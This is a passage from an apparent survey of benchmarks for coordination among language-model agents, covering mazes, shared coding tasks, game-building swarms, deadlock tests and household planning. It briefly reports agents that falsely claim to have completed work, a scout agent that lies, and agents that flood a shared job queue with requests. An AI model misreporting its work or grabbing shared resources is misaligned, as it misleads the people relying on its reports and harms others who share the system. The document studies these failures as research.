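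A larger team does not always do worse, and the designer can influence how much each agent has to read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a shared datastore that returns a limited number of messages per request, ranked by their relevance and by how often other messages cite them. On four benchmarks, groups improved as they grew to eight agents. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, they improved up to sixteen agents on three of the four. These findings are compatible with the sorting results because agents on these benchmarks pool evidence that they find as they work, and an answer may not need every agent's contribution, whereas a sorted list is wrong if even one segment is missing.

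### Two halves of a maze

Agents sorting numbers already share a vocabulary, but in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents must first agree on how to describe what they see. A program draws a 6×6 maze of open squares and walls and gives each agent a copy with about half the squares hidden. Together, the two copies show the whole maze. The agents can talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move before making it.

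A model judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. A program compares the route with the real maze under many possible coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable reading. If the shortest route has length $a$ and the agents stop at distance $b$ from the goal, they score

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

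Before pairing the models, Davidson and colleagues tested each one alone, first with the full maze and then with both half-hidden copies. The second test measures whether a model can combine the halves without having to communicate. The 32 models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. About half came close to a perfect score on the full maze, and about a third did significantly worse with the half-hidden copies. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with another instance of themselves than when working alone. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini can both solve the mazes alone, but two o3 agents scored 0.88 and two GPT-4.1-mini agents only 0.39. Scores fell the most for small distilled models, which developers had trained to imitate a larger one. The drop reflects the difficulty of agreeing on each move as well as the difficulty of sharing the map, since a single agent doesn't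 need anyone's agreement to move.

One conversation between two Grok 3 agents shows how such a loss can happen. The first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so neither agent detected the mismatch. They then ruled out an open square that they mistook for a wall, and headed for a wall that they mistook for an open square. Both agents were competent but failed because their conventions differed, much like the models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different driving rules.

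#### Pairs of different models

Pairing a weak model with a strong one usually helped the weak one, but the pair rarely matched two copies of the strong one. This is a little surprising, because the strong agent can veto any bad move. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening messages, o3 tended to define a coordinate system, list every square it could see and ask for the missing ones, while GPT-4.1-mini tended to suggest a first step. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1-mini's style and planned one move at a time.

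To test whether the opening itself made the difference, Davidson and colleagues let o3 write one message and then replaced o3 with a copy of the weaker model. That one message substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given away the route. The longer the weaker agents had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. Help from a stronger model therefore seems more valuable at the start, at least in a task where the first few messages fix the language for the rest.

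Pairing an agent with a stronger partner does not always improve the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and between 0.35 and 0.36 with the stronger GPT-4.1, and pairs of Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini did worse than either model did with its own copy. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, scored only 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini began, which was better than two Gemini agents (0.76). As with the Overcooked programs, an agent's score with copies of itself is a poor guide to its results with other partners. Grok-3-mini was the most dependable partner among the everyday models, perhaps because it noticed its partners' mistakes. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and reported a wall. Grok-3-mini pointed out that this contradicted what Gemini had said earlier, and Gemini corrected itself.

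These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. The experiment with o3's opening message will probably remain informative for longer, because it changes one thing and measures the effect.

### When the shared facts are misleading

In the maze, half the information leaves an agent uncertain. Anthropic used a harder arrangement, which psychologists call a hidden profile, where partial information points to the wrong answer. Suppose four agents have to choose between two surgeons for a job. All four know the same three points in favour of the first surgeon, and each knows one further point in favour of the second. To every agent, the first surgeon leads by three points to one. If they put all their facts together, the second leads by four to three. (Real scenarios weigh the facts instead of counting them, but the principle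 is the same.)

Groups of four agents, with the facts split among them, discussed choices such as hiring, investing and buying property, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models succeeded 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

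If each agent voted by tossing a coin, at least three of the four would choose the better option 31% of the time. Most of the discussions led to no better results than random voting, and the worst results were clearly below it, as one would expect of agents that rely on the facts they have in common. Groups of people make the same mistake. Members don't mention what only they know, or they mention it and drop it once the others seem to agree. These two failures need different remedies, but the vote count doesn't show which one occurred.

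Encouraging agents to trust a lone dissenter could also backfire. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that believed every surprising report would do better in the hiring discussion but worse with the lying scout. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that it was better at judging reports, not just more trusting.

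### Could the designer simply pool the data?

One agent with all the information did better than a team on the sorted lists, the mazes and the hiring decisions. In these particular tasks, the experimenters created the difficulty by splitting the information. A sensible designer would give it all to one agent, since it would fit in what a model can read at once. A 6×6 maze has only 36 squares. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, each agent's share of the data averages 312 tokens, so a hundred agents' shares total about 31,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of each model's limit.

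Outside the laboratory, agents may be unable to pool their information. Some data don't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a code base that is too long for one agent, or in which agents have permission to read different files. Privacy rules may stop two hospitals from merging their patient records even if they share an operating theatre. When agents belong to different owners, no single designer can make them share their data or even use the same message format.

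None of these results shows that context length justifies using a team, which would require a task where one well-equipped agent scores below the team. A single agent given all the data does struggle long before its context window is full. At the easiest level, a GPT-OSS-120B agent's score fell from 97% to 20% as the data grew from two shares to a hundred. But a team of a hundred agents did worse, at 10%. An agent that could run code would also have had little trouble adding or sorting 31,000 tokens of numbers.

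Privacy is a better reason to split the data, but the tests let an agent send everything it has, as o3 did in its best openings in the maze. A hospital's agent couldn't begin by listing its patients. A test for private data would have to score what the agents reveal as well as what they achieve, and a model that succeeds now by telling its partner everything might do badly on it. The current tests best fit agents that are free to share but start with different information, such as coding agents that have read different files.

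When the agents have different owners, the results for mixed pairs matter most, because a company can choose its own agent but not its partner's. The maze experiments suggest that a company should have a strong model send the first message, even if a cheaper one takes over afterward.

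## Tasks in which agents change the same code

Two coding agents can depend on each other even if both can read every file. Suppose they are extending Pillow, an image library. One agent has to keep images editable after the library saves them, and the other has to make the library back up any existing file before overwriting it. The two features are compatible, but both agents have to change the saving function, and each may do so in a way that breaks the other's feature.

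Software suits this kind of test because programmers already have tools for combining work and checking the result. Each agent submits a patch, a list of the lines it has added and removed. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, can combine two patches if they change different parts of a file. If they change the same part in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict. Even a clean merge can produce a program that doesn't work, so automatic tests run the combined code. The test results depend on both agents' patches, and nobody has to judge how well the agents cooperated.

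### Pairs of features that collide

The 652 tasks in *CooperBench* all follow this pattern and come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Eight of the researchers, all with a background in software engineering, started from real changes to these libraries and added other features that a team might plausibly want at the same time. They wrote tests for every feature and one combined solution for each group of features. The combined solution passes all the tests, which proves that any two features in the group are compatible. Each pair of features in a group is one task, so a group of six features yields 15 tasks. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict.

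The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. There are only 199 of them, so most appear in several pairs. Two libraries, Jinja and Click, supply 250 of the 652 tasks. A model that can't write a particular feature will fail every pair that includes it, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 652 unrelated tasks would.

Each agent receives a description of its own feature, with examples and a list of files that may be relevant. It works on its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's description, its partner's changes, or the tests. It may take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt. The instructions warn them that git will merge their work and tell them to agree on exact line ranges.

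When both agents finish, git tries to merge their patches. If the merged code doesn't pass the tests, the evaluation program keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, it uses a small language model to clean up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features, but the agents may swap or redivide the work.

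### How much the pairs lost

The researchers compared each pair with a single agent that had to build both features.

| Model | Single agent | Pair | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the single agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 | 27% |

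*CooperBench* found that pairs of agents lost about two fifths of what one agent could do, but the paper describes this loss in two ways that seem to disagree. The main text gives GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a success rate of 25% in pairs, "around 50% lower" than a single agent, while the abstract gives an average loss of 30%. The 50% figure is rounded up from the relative losses of the two best models, which are 42% and 45% by the number of tasks solved. The 30% figure is an average over all five models, but the same counts give an average loss of 43% of the single agent's score, or 15 percentage points. The paper's own calculation, which adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks, gives 41%. A later abstract, for a conference in October 2026, says "at least 30%", which fits the counts.

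The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This makes sense, because a pair can hardly do worse on tasks that a single agent already fails, and it can spare more effort for coordination on easy ones. The later abstract reports that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even where each agent could build its own feature alone. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks and agents solved 3 out of 10. The human result shows that two people can do these tasks without seeing each other's code, but the developers may also have been better programmers, so the comparison with each agent's own ability is stronger evidence of poor coordination.

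In a small experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, success would have fallen even if coordination had become no harder. At the two-agent rate, four features would all work in about 47% of runs. The observed rate was only 30%, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

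### What the agents' messages achieved

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but pairs scored almost the same without them. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time either way, and no model's score changed by more than 1.4 points. The agents probably used their messages badly, since so many pairs failed on features that each agent could build alone.

Messages did help some agents avoid conflicting changes. Under git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs would have succeeded 20.4% of the time with messages and 13.9% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar gain. The advantage disappeared once the evaluation program kept both agents' lines, because this also repaired many of the conflicts between agents that couldn't exchange messages. The finding that messages don't raise success therefore depends partly on this repair step, and the same messages would have been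 useful in a project that rejects every conflicting change.

In one run, two agents each had to add an option to a Jinja function that groups a list, for example users by city. The first agent's option treats "CA" and "ca" as different and should be off by default. The second agent's option reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same short list of settings at the top of the function. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, and agreed who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both options in its own version, but it reported the first option as on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

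The researchers conclude that agents are much better at agreeing on where to edit ("spatial coordination") than on what the code should do ("semantic coordination"). The researchers' prompt probably contributed to this gap, since it repeatedly requested line ranges but included little about how the two features should behave together. Also telling agents to confirm default values and function names would be an easy way to test how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

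To find the causes of failure, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 21 (42%) to failures of expectation, in which an agent knew its partner's plan but wrote its own code as if the partner's would not be there. In one run, an agent announced that it would call its partner's function, the partner said where that function would go, and the merge still failed. Another 16 (32%) were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent reported with a tick mark that it had added two settings, but the merged code had only one. The remaining 13 (26%) were failures of communication, such as a direct question that never got an answer. The sample is small, so another could easily change the order of the causes. Assigning one cause to each run also takes judgement, which is a difficulty for any attempt to explain why a team failed.

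Pairs occasionally coordinated well. They agreed on roles and both confirmed the split, or they reserved exact blocks of lines. A few negotiated, with one agent offering two complete plans so that its partner only had to pick one. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Early plans may be more common in pairs that would have done well anyway, although the difference held at seven of eight difficulty levels. A test like Davidson and colleagues' maze experiment, in which o3 wrote the first message and then left, would show whether the plan itself reduces conflicts.

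### GPT-5.5 and a shared repository

The same project later tested GPT-5.5, mostly in Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, and varied how the agents worked together. In one arrangement, the two agents could also fetch each other's code from a shared git repository. In another, a lead and a member shared a task list and a folder, and the lead combined and tested both patches before submitting the result. One report (CooperBench, 2026) covers the full set of tasks, and another from three days later (CooperBench, 2026) covers a subset of 50 pairs.

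| Arrangement | 50 pairs | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 27% | not tested |
| One agent builds both features | 51% | 56% |
| Two agents with a shared repository | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member | 62% | 61% |
| Lead and member, without a formal procedure for requests | 70% | 62% |

With messages only, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents did no better than pairs of GPT-5 agents, and achieved about half as much as a single agent. The subset and the agent program were different, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a better model did not remove the problem. Access to each other's code helped much more. On the subset, 31 of 50 lead-and-member pairs succeeded with a shared folder, compared with 15 of 46 without it.

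The smaller differences are less reliable. A shared repository seemed to do better than a single agent on the subset, but it did worse on the full set. The best arrangement on the subset fell from 70% to 62% on the full set, a typical drop when one picks the best of several noisy results. The experimenters estimate the noise on the subset at about 7 points. In mini-swe-agent, a simpler agent program, the lead and member scored 58% and a single agent 56%, so the benefit of a lead also depends on the software around the model.

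Most failures occurred when the agents combined their work. On the full set, 72% of the failures with a shared repository came from patches that did not apply or code that could not start its tests. With a lead, this share was 87%, because the lead repaired many conflicts but sometimes left broken code. In one series with mini-swe-agent, 22 of the 50 pairs merged without a conflict but still failed, for instance because both agents had written the same helper function differently.

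The most recent scores are higher, but they come from a different set of tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents turn repeated problems into rules, such as a mandatory review whenever someone changes a shared interface. The program that runs the agents then enforces these rules. Pairs using this system solved 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%), compared with 74.4% for a lead and member and 59.1% for ordinary pairs. Du and colleagues excluded the other 183 tasks as broken. If they are right, over a quarter of the benchmark is faulty, and comparisons between arrangements on the same tasks are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

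In their test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26, pairs without the rules solved 13, and pairs with the rules solved 28. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance. The drop from 26 to 13 is less likely to be, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a similar drop in January.

### Swarms that build a game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents built a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. As in the company's search for vulnerabilities, each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents also had a shared repository and worked for 12 hours. Anthropic tried five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and three prompts. The first prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. The second listed the teams to form, such as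 core programming and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The games ran at speeds that did not suit people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Their quality was therefore little help in judging which swarms had coordinated well, so Anthropic measured how the agents had worked.

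One measure is the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. A pull request is a proposal to change the main version of a project. If it conflicts with other changes and nobody resolves the conflict, it stays open or the agent abandons it. The merged share fell as swarms grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and merged very few of them.

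The other measure, code sharing, shows how far agents worked in files that others had also written. Let $s_{if}$ be the fraction of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote, so that others wrote $1 - s_{if}$. The agent's code sharing is the average of $1 - s_{if}$ over its files, with more weight on files where it wrote more:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_f s_{if}\,(1 - s_{if})}{\sum_f s_{if}}.$$

Suppose the game has a map file and a combat file of 100 lines each. An agent writes 90 lines of the map and 20 lines of the combat code, and other agents write the rest. Others therefore wrote 10% of the map file and 80% of the combat file. The agent's code sharing is

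$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.23.$$

A plain average would give 0.45, but the weighting accounts for the agent doing most of its work in a file that it wrote almost entirely by itself. Its score would be 0 if it had written the whole map and no combat code, and 0.9 if it had written only ten lines in each file. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent, which can fail to show that a few agents connect the work of all the others.

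Either measure alone would be misleading, because agents can merge everything by never touching one another's files, or get a high code-sharing score by all editing the same files while most of their work is wasted. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 came close to the second case. They worked on the same files, but their pull requests often conflicted and were abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the median agent had its files almost to itself. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its requests while also sharing files to a relatively high degree, though code sharing was fairly low for every model.

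### Is it a failure to avoid shared files?

Anthropic treats the low code sharing of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as evading the problem, since their agents hardly worked together. But a human team might also give each file an owner to avoid conflicts. Two agents can coordinate well with a code-sharing score of zero if one builds the map, the other builds the combat system, and they agree on how the two connect.

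Experiments on pairs of features suggest that dividing work between agents is a good strategy when the parts are separable. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 14 pairs with especially heavy overlap. When a planning agent divided the work among several agents working in parallel, they solved 2 pairs. When agents worked in sequence, each building on the previous one's code, they solved 5, the same as a single agent. On separable work, two agents working in parallel took about half as long, and neither feature was lost. These results come from small samples and single runs.

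It is hard to know in advance which case applies, because agents can divide files cleanly only if they know which files each feature will change, and they often find out only by writing the code. When the planner tried to separate the overlapping features by region, 12 of 14 merges had conflicts. On these features, it helped to have each agent leave a small test for its feature that the next agent had to keep passing. This raised the number of successful pairs from 5 to 8, and in all three additional pairs the second agent no longer broke the first one's feature. On two other sets, where such damage was less of a problem, the tests took time and the number of successful pairs fell by one.

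For the game, the most useful evidence would be how well different agents' files work together. Suppose the map measures distance in tiles and the combat code expects metres. The swarm could merge every pull request and still produce a game in which arrows hit targets that should be out of range. Tests that use several agents' files at once would reveal such mismatches, and a count of systems that two agents had unknowingly built separately would reveal duplicated work. If the parts fit and nothing was built twice, the agents organised the work well by keeping to their own files. The forum posts would help explain the result by showing whether the agents had agreed on how to divide the work and connect their parts, or had ended up working separately without a plan.

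Giving the same models work they can't divide between them would also help. If pairs of Mythos Preview agents did well on heavily overlapping features, their low code sharing in the game would look like a preference, whereas poor results would make it look more like a way to avoid something they can't yet do. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the agents could always stay in their own files.

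## Tasks that require joint timing, shared resources or joint plans

The agents that built Anthropic's game could avoid one another by working only in their own files. A benchmark designer can prevent this by requiring agents to act within moments of each other, share a tool that only one can use at a time, or carry out a single plan in the right order.

### Acting at the right time

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game for teams of three, built to vary how closely in time agents have to act. The agents gather wood and ore, make tools, fight monsters and climb down through nine levels. In each new game, a program randomly selects which trees, rocks, monsters and building sites need more than one agent, so a team can't rely on a memorised pattern. Each agent reads a text description of its surroundings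 and picks one action. The game moves on only when all three have chosen, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage.

In a handover task, one agent starts a job, for example by striking a rock, and another must finish it before a deadline. The deadline is at most 17 steps after the first agent's action on the easiest setting and at most 6 on the hardest. In a synchronous task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of the same target, face it and act in the same step. Some synchronous tasks give a smaller reward to an agent that acts alone, and others give nothing unless all the agents act together.

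Handovers were easier for most models, since the second agent can arrive a little late. On the strict synchronous tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models earned 9%. Building a shelter was harder still. The agents have to collect ten units of wood and five of stone, meet at the site and coordinate the building work. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the reward for construction, and no other language model earned more than 2%. Construction takes many steps, but each prompt contains only the last eight turns and a private note of up to 1,000 characters. A low construction score can therefore come from poor planning or note-keeping as well as poor timing.

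Messages mattered far more here than for the pairs of coding agents. When Tessera and colleagues removed them in the hardest setting, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Both models' progress on tasks one agent can do alone changed much less. This makes sense, because an agent can see where its teammates are but not when they intend to strike.

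#### Why the difficulty setting made no difference

Raising the difficulty shortens the deadlines, makes more tasks require all three agents, and lowers an agent's chance of succeeding at another role's work from 70% to 10%. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same. The total score, a percentage of the maximum reward, should therefore fall as difficulty rises.

| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
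|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Programs trained on the game for a billion steps | 21.4% | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Scripted team that can see the whole game | 31.1% | 28.3% | 11.4% |

The score did fall for the trained programs and the scripted team, so the setting works. But it changes the score only of teams that come close to succeeding, and the average language model seems to coordinate too poorly for it to matter. For example, if agent 2 usually needs 30 steps to reach the rock, it will miss a deadline of 17 steps as surely as one of 6. An agent that needs 10 steps would meet the first deadline but miss the second.

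The scoring rule may also hide differences between teams. Each achievement counts once per game, so a team that manages one joint strike by luck gets the same credit as a team that manages it every time. On the hardest setting, six open-weight models had coordination scores between 7.2% and 9.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so there is little reason to rank one above another. Telling such teams apart would require easier joint tasks, such as a rock beside the starting point with no deadline, and a score that counts repeated successes.

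ALEM separates strong teams from weak ones, and it shows that a model can do relatively well on ordinary tasks but poorly on coordination. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% on ordinary tasks, the second-highest among the language models, but only 4.2% on coordination. The much smaller Gemma-4-26B scored 5.9% on ordinary tasks and 9.5% on coordination.

Poor navigation can also lower a coordination score, since an agent that misreads the map can't be in the right place at the right time, but it is hard to tell by how much. Tessera and colleagues compared Gemma-4-31B playing alone with a team of three on the hardest setting, counting only ordinary tasks. The lone agent scored 12.8% and the team 7.3%, even though a team gets credit for anything that any member achieves. The team setting adds difficulty, but part of the drop comes from the penalty for doing another role's work. Starting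 the agents next to their joint targets would remove the effect of navigation more directly.

### Sharing tools without blocking each other

Suppose two coding agents each need a test server and a database to finish a job, and only one agent can hold each tool at a time. Each agent takes the first tool on its list, keeps it, and waits for the second. Agent 1's list begins with the server and agent 2's with the database.

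| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the server | Takes the database |
| 2 | Waits for the database | Waits for the server |
| 3 | Still waits | Still waits |

Two agents that need the same two tools can deadlock, meaning that each waits for something another waiting agent holds. This happens when each agent takes a different tool and keeps it while waiting for the other. Taking a tool and keeping it is sensible for either agent alone, because it would have both tools by the second step. Being better at the job doesn't help, because neither agent can start it. Giving up doesn't necessarily help either, because if both agents drop their tools after one step and begin again, they take the same tools and block each other again.

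The agents can avoid the deadlock if both always take the server first. One gets it and the other waits without holding anything, so the database stays free for the agent that can use it. This rule is also the same for both agents, but the important difference is that it still works when everyone follows it.

#### Philosophers and forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the classic version of this problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. In each of 30 timesteps, an agent can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats and then puts them down automatically.

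In the simultaneous version, all agents choose before they see what the others do. If everyone grabs the left fork, each agent holds one fork and nobody can eat. In the sequential version, the agents take turns and see the result of earlier moves. They still deadlock if all five grab the left fork in turn, but each agent has a chance to notice the danger and wait.

| Agent | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Deadlocks, sequential |
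|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Random moves led to the fewest deadlocks because agents that act at random rarely all do the same thing. Each condition had only 20 to 30 runs, so GPT-5.2 may deadlock no more often than random agents, and most differences between the models are uncertain. A group with fewer deadlocks can also eat less. In the simultaneous version, the random group ate 0.30 meals per timestep, while GPT-5.2's group ate 0.45.

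The sequential results need even more caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks there, but its five agents together averaged fewer than two meals per run. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say they also count a run as a deadlock if any philosopher hasn't eaten enough by the end, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 0% deadlock rate. They attribute Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate to its frequent waiting, which made up about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked runs. A group can therefore score badly because its agents are too cautious, as well as because they grab resources too quickly.

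#### Messages and rules

Most of the remaining experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most deadlocks. One round of messages left its deadlock rate almost unchanged, at 87%. Three rounds of discussion before each move reduced the rate to 0%, and five rounds reduced it to 5%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that agents need several rounds to agree on different roles.

Their published prompts suggest a simpler explanation. In the one-round version, an agent writes its message and its action in the same reply, so its neighbours apparently can't read the message until they have chosen their own actions. In the other versions, the agents discuss their plans before acting. If the program worked this way, the comparison shows that messages must arrive before the decision, but not whether one round would be enough if they did. A version with one round of discussion before each action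 would settle the question.

Short additions to the prompt worked about as well as discussion:

- Agents that had to predict their neighbours' moves deadlocked in 5% of runs.
- Agents that sometimes waited before grabbing had no deadlocks, but ate only about 8 meals per run.
- Agents in even-numbered seats that took the right fork first, while those in odd-numbered seats took the left, had no deadlocks and ate about 22 meals.

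The model could follow a good rule when it had one, so its 90% rate reflects a failure to find such a rule without help. An experiment meant to measure the ability to find a rule has to leave the rule out of the prompt.

The deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% when the group grew to ten philosophers, because a deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork at the same moment. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that adding agents makes a coordination problem harder.

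#### A flooded job queue

Agents can also waste a shared resource without deadlocking. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested access 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An agent that asks more often than the others is more likely to get a free slot, but if all of them do so, none gains an advantage and the requests use up the bandwidth. Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the similarity of agents that run on the same model, and suggests a forum where they could agree on rules. A simple rule such as "ask once a minute" might be enough if every agent followed it. But if each agent cares only about its own jobs, it has a reason to break the rule, and the failure is closer to conflict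 than to miscoordination. Agents that work for different users may have no common goal, so how they should share a resource is a separate question.

To measure the loss, one would have to compare the number of accepted jobs (117), rather than the number of requests, with the number of jobs the system could have run if the agents had taken turns.

### Following one plan

The household tasks in *CoCoBench* require teams of two to four agents to follow a joint plan. They divide almost evenly among the four kinds of dependence described earlier, which the benchmark calls "coordination constructs". Typical tasks are:

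- Task allocation: putting away food and switching off a light.
- Sequential ordering: putting an apple and a tomato in a cabinet and closing it only when both are inside.
- Mutual exclusion: slicing different foods with one knife.
- Handoff: moving objects to a desk by way of a side table.

Each run receives a success mark for the final state and a separate score between 0 and 1 for the way the team worked. For the shared knife, this score is

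$$C = \left(1 - \frac{c}{a}\right)\min\left(1, \frac{M^*}{L}\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts to use the knife, $c$ the number of collisions, $L$ the number of steps the team took and $M^*$ the number in a reference plan. Suppose the reference plan takes 14 steps. A team that makes four attempts with one collision and finishes in 20 steps scores $0.75 \times 0.7 = 0.525$. A team that picks up the knife once and gives up after five steps scores 1, even though it has sliced nothing. The model Cosmos3-Nano-16B averaged 0.86 on these tasks while completing 1.7% of them. The score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

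#### Failures that the total hides

The success rates alone already show large differences between the four kinds of task.

| Model | All tasks | Allocation | Ordering | Exclusion | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% | 57.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 38.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

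Kimi-K2.6 scored a middling 57.6% overall, but it did very well when agents had to share a knife and almost always failed when a cabinet had to stay open until the end. Qwen3-VL-8B could divide independent chores but could do little else. On a benchmark with only such chores, this small model would rank far above Claude Opus 4.8.

For Opus 4.8, the total understates how well the model coordinates. About 70% of its failures were on allocation tasks, where agents depend on one another least. Across all four kinds of task, it produced plans that broke no rule in 96.3% of runs. Its teams mostly failed by leaving work unfinished, and their agents rarely interfered with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem, succeeding in 63.1% of runs but producing a plan that broke no rule in only 47.2%. A team could, for example, close the cabinet too early, reopen it and still reach the right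 final state. In a real kitchen, that might waste a little time, but a similar mistake with a database could be serious.

*CoCoBench* claims that its four scores measure separate abilities, because applying all four formulas to GPT-5.6-sol's runs showed almost no correlation between them. This is weak evidence, since the model's average scores were at least 0.96 on three of the four kinds of task, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly. The uneven results of the weaker models support the claim better.

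#### One planner or several agents

In the main results, a single model receives every agent's observations and chooses all their actions. The agents don't need to communicate, so these scores measure how well a model can plan for a team. They provide little evidence about whether separate agents would agree on a plan.

The researchers also tested four of the models on 240 of the tasks with a separate planner for each agent. The single planner succeeded 48.0% of the time and the separate planners 36.7%. Letting the agents broadcast a short note each round raised their success rate to 39.6%, closing about a quarter of the gap. Two agents can still reach for the same knife because the notes arrive a round late. The same delay apparently occurs in the one-round version of the fork problem. Exchanging plans before the first move might help more.

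Removing the images left the success rate about the same (42.3% without them, 40.6% with them), because the text lists the relevant objects and available actions. Trouble interpreting images therefore doesn't explain the failures. Difficulty with the required answer format is a more serious problem and ended 17.5% of the runs by open-weight models.

### Choosing a type of dependence

Each design makes agents depend on one another in a different way, but each also requires skills unrelated to teamwork. Latency, the time a model takes to reply, matters only if the environment keeps changing during that time.

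| Type of dependence | What it tests | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Handover before a deadline | Whether one agent follows up another's action soon enough | Navigation skill; latency in real-time tests |
| Action in the same step | Whether agents agree on a target and a moment | Navigation skill; latency in real-time tests |
| Tools that only one agent can hold | Whether agents avoid blocking each other | Rules hidden in the prompt; messages that arrive after the move; a habit of waiting |
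| Limited capacity, as in a job queue | Whether agents hold back when others need the resource | Latency, since faster agents can send more requests; agents with different goals |
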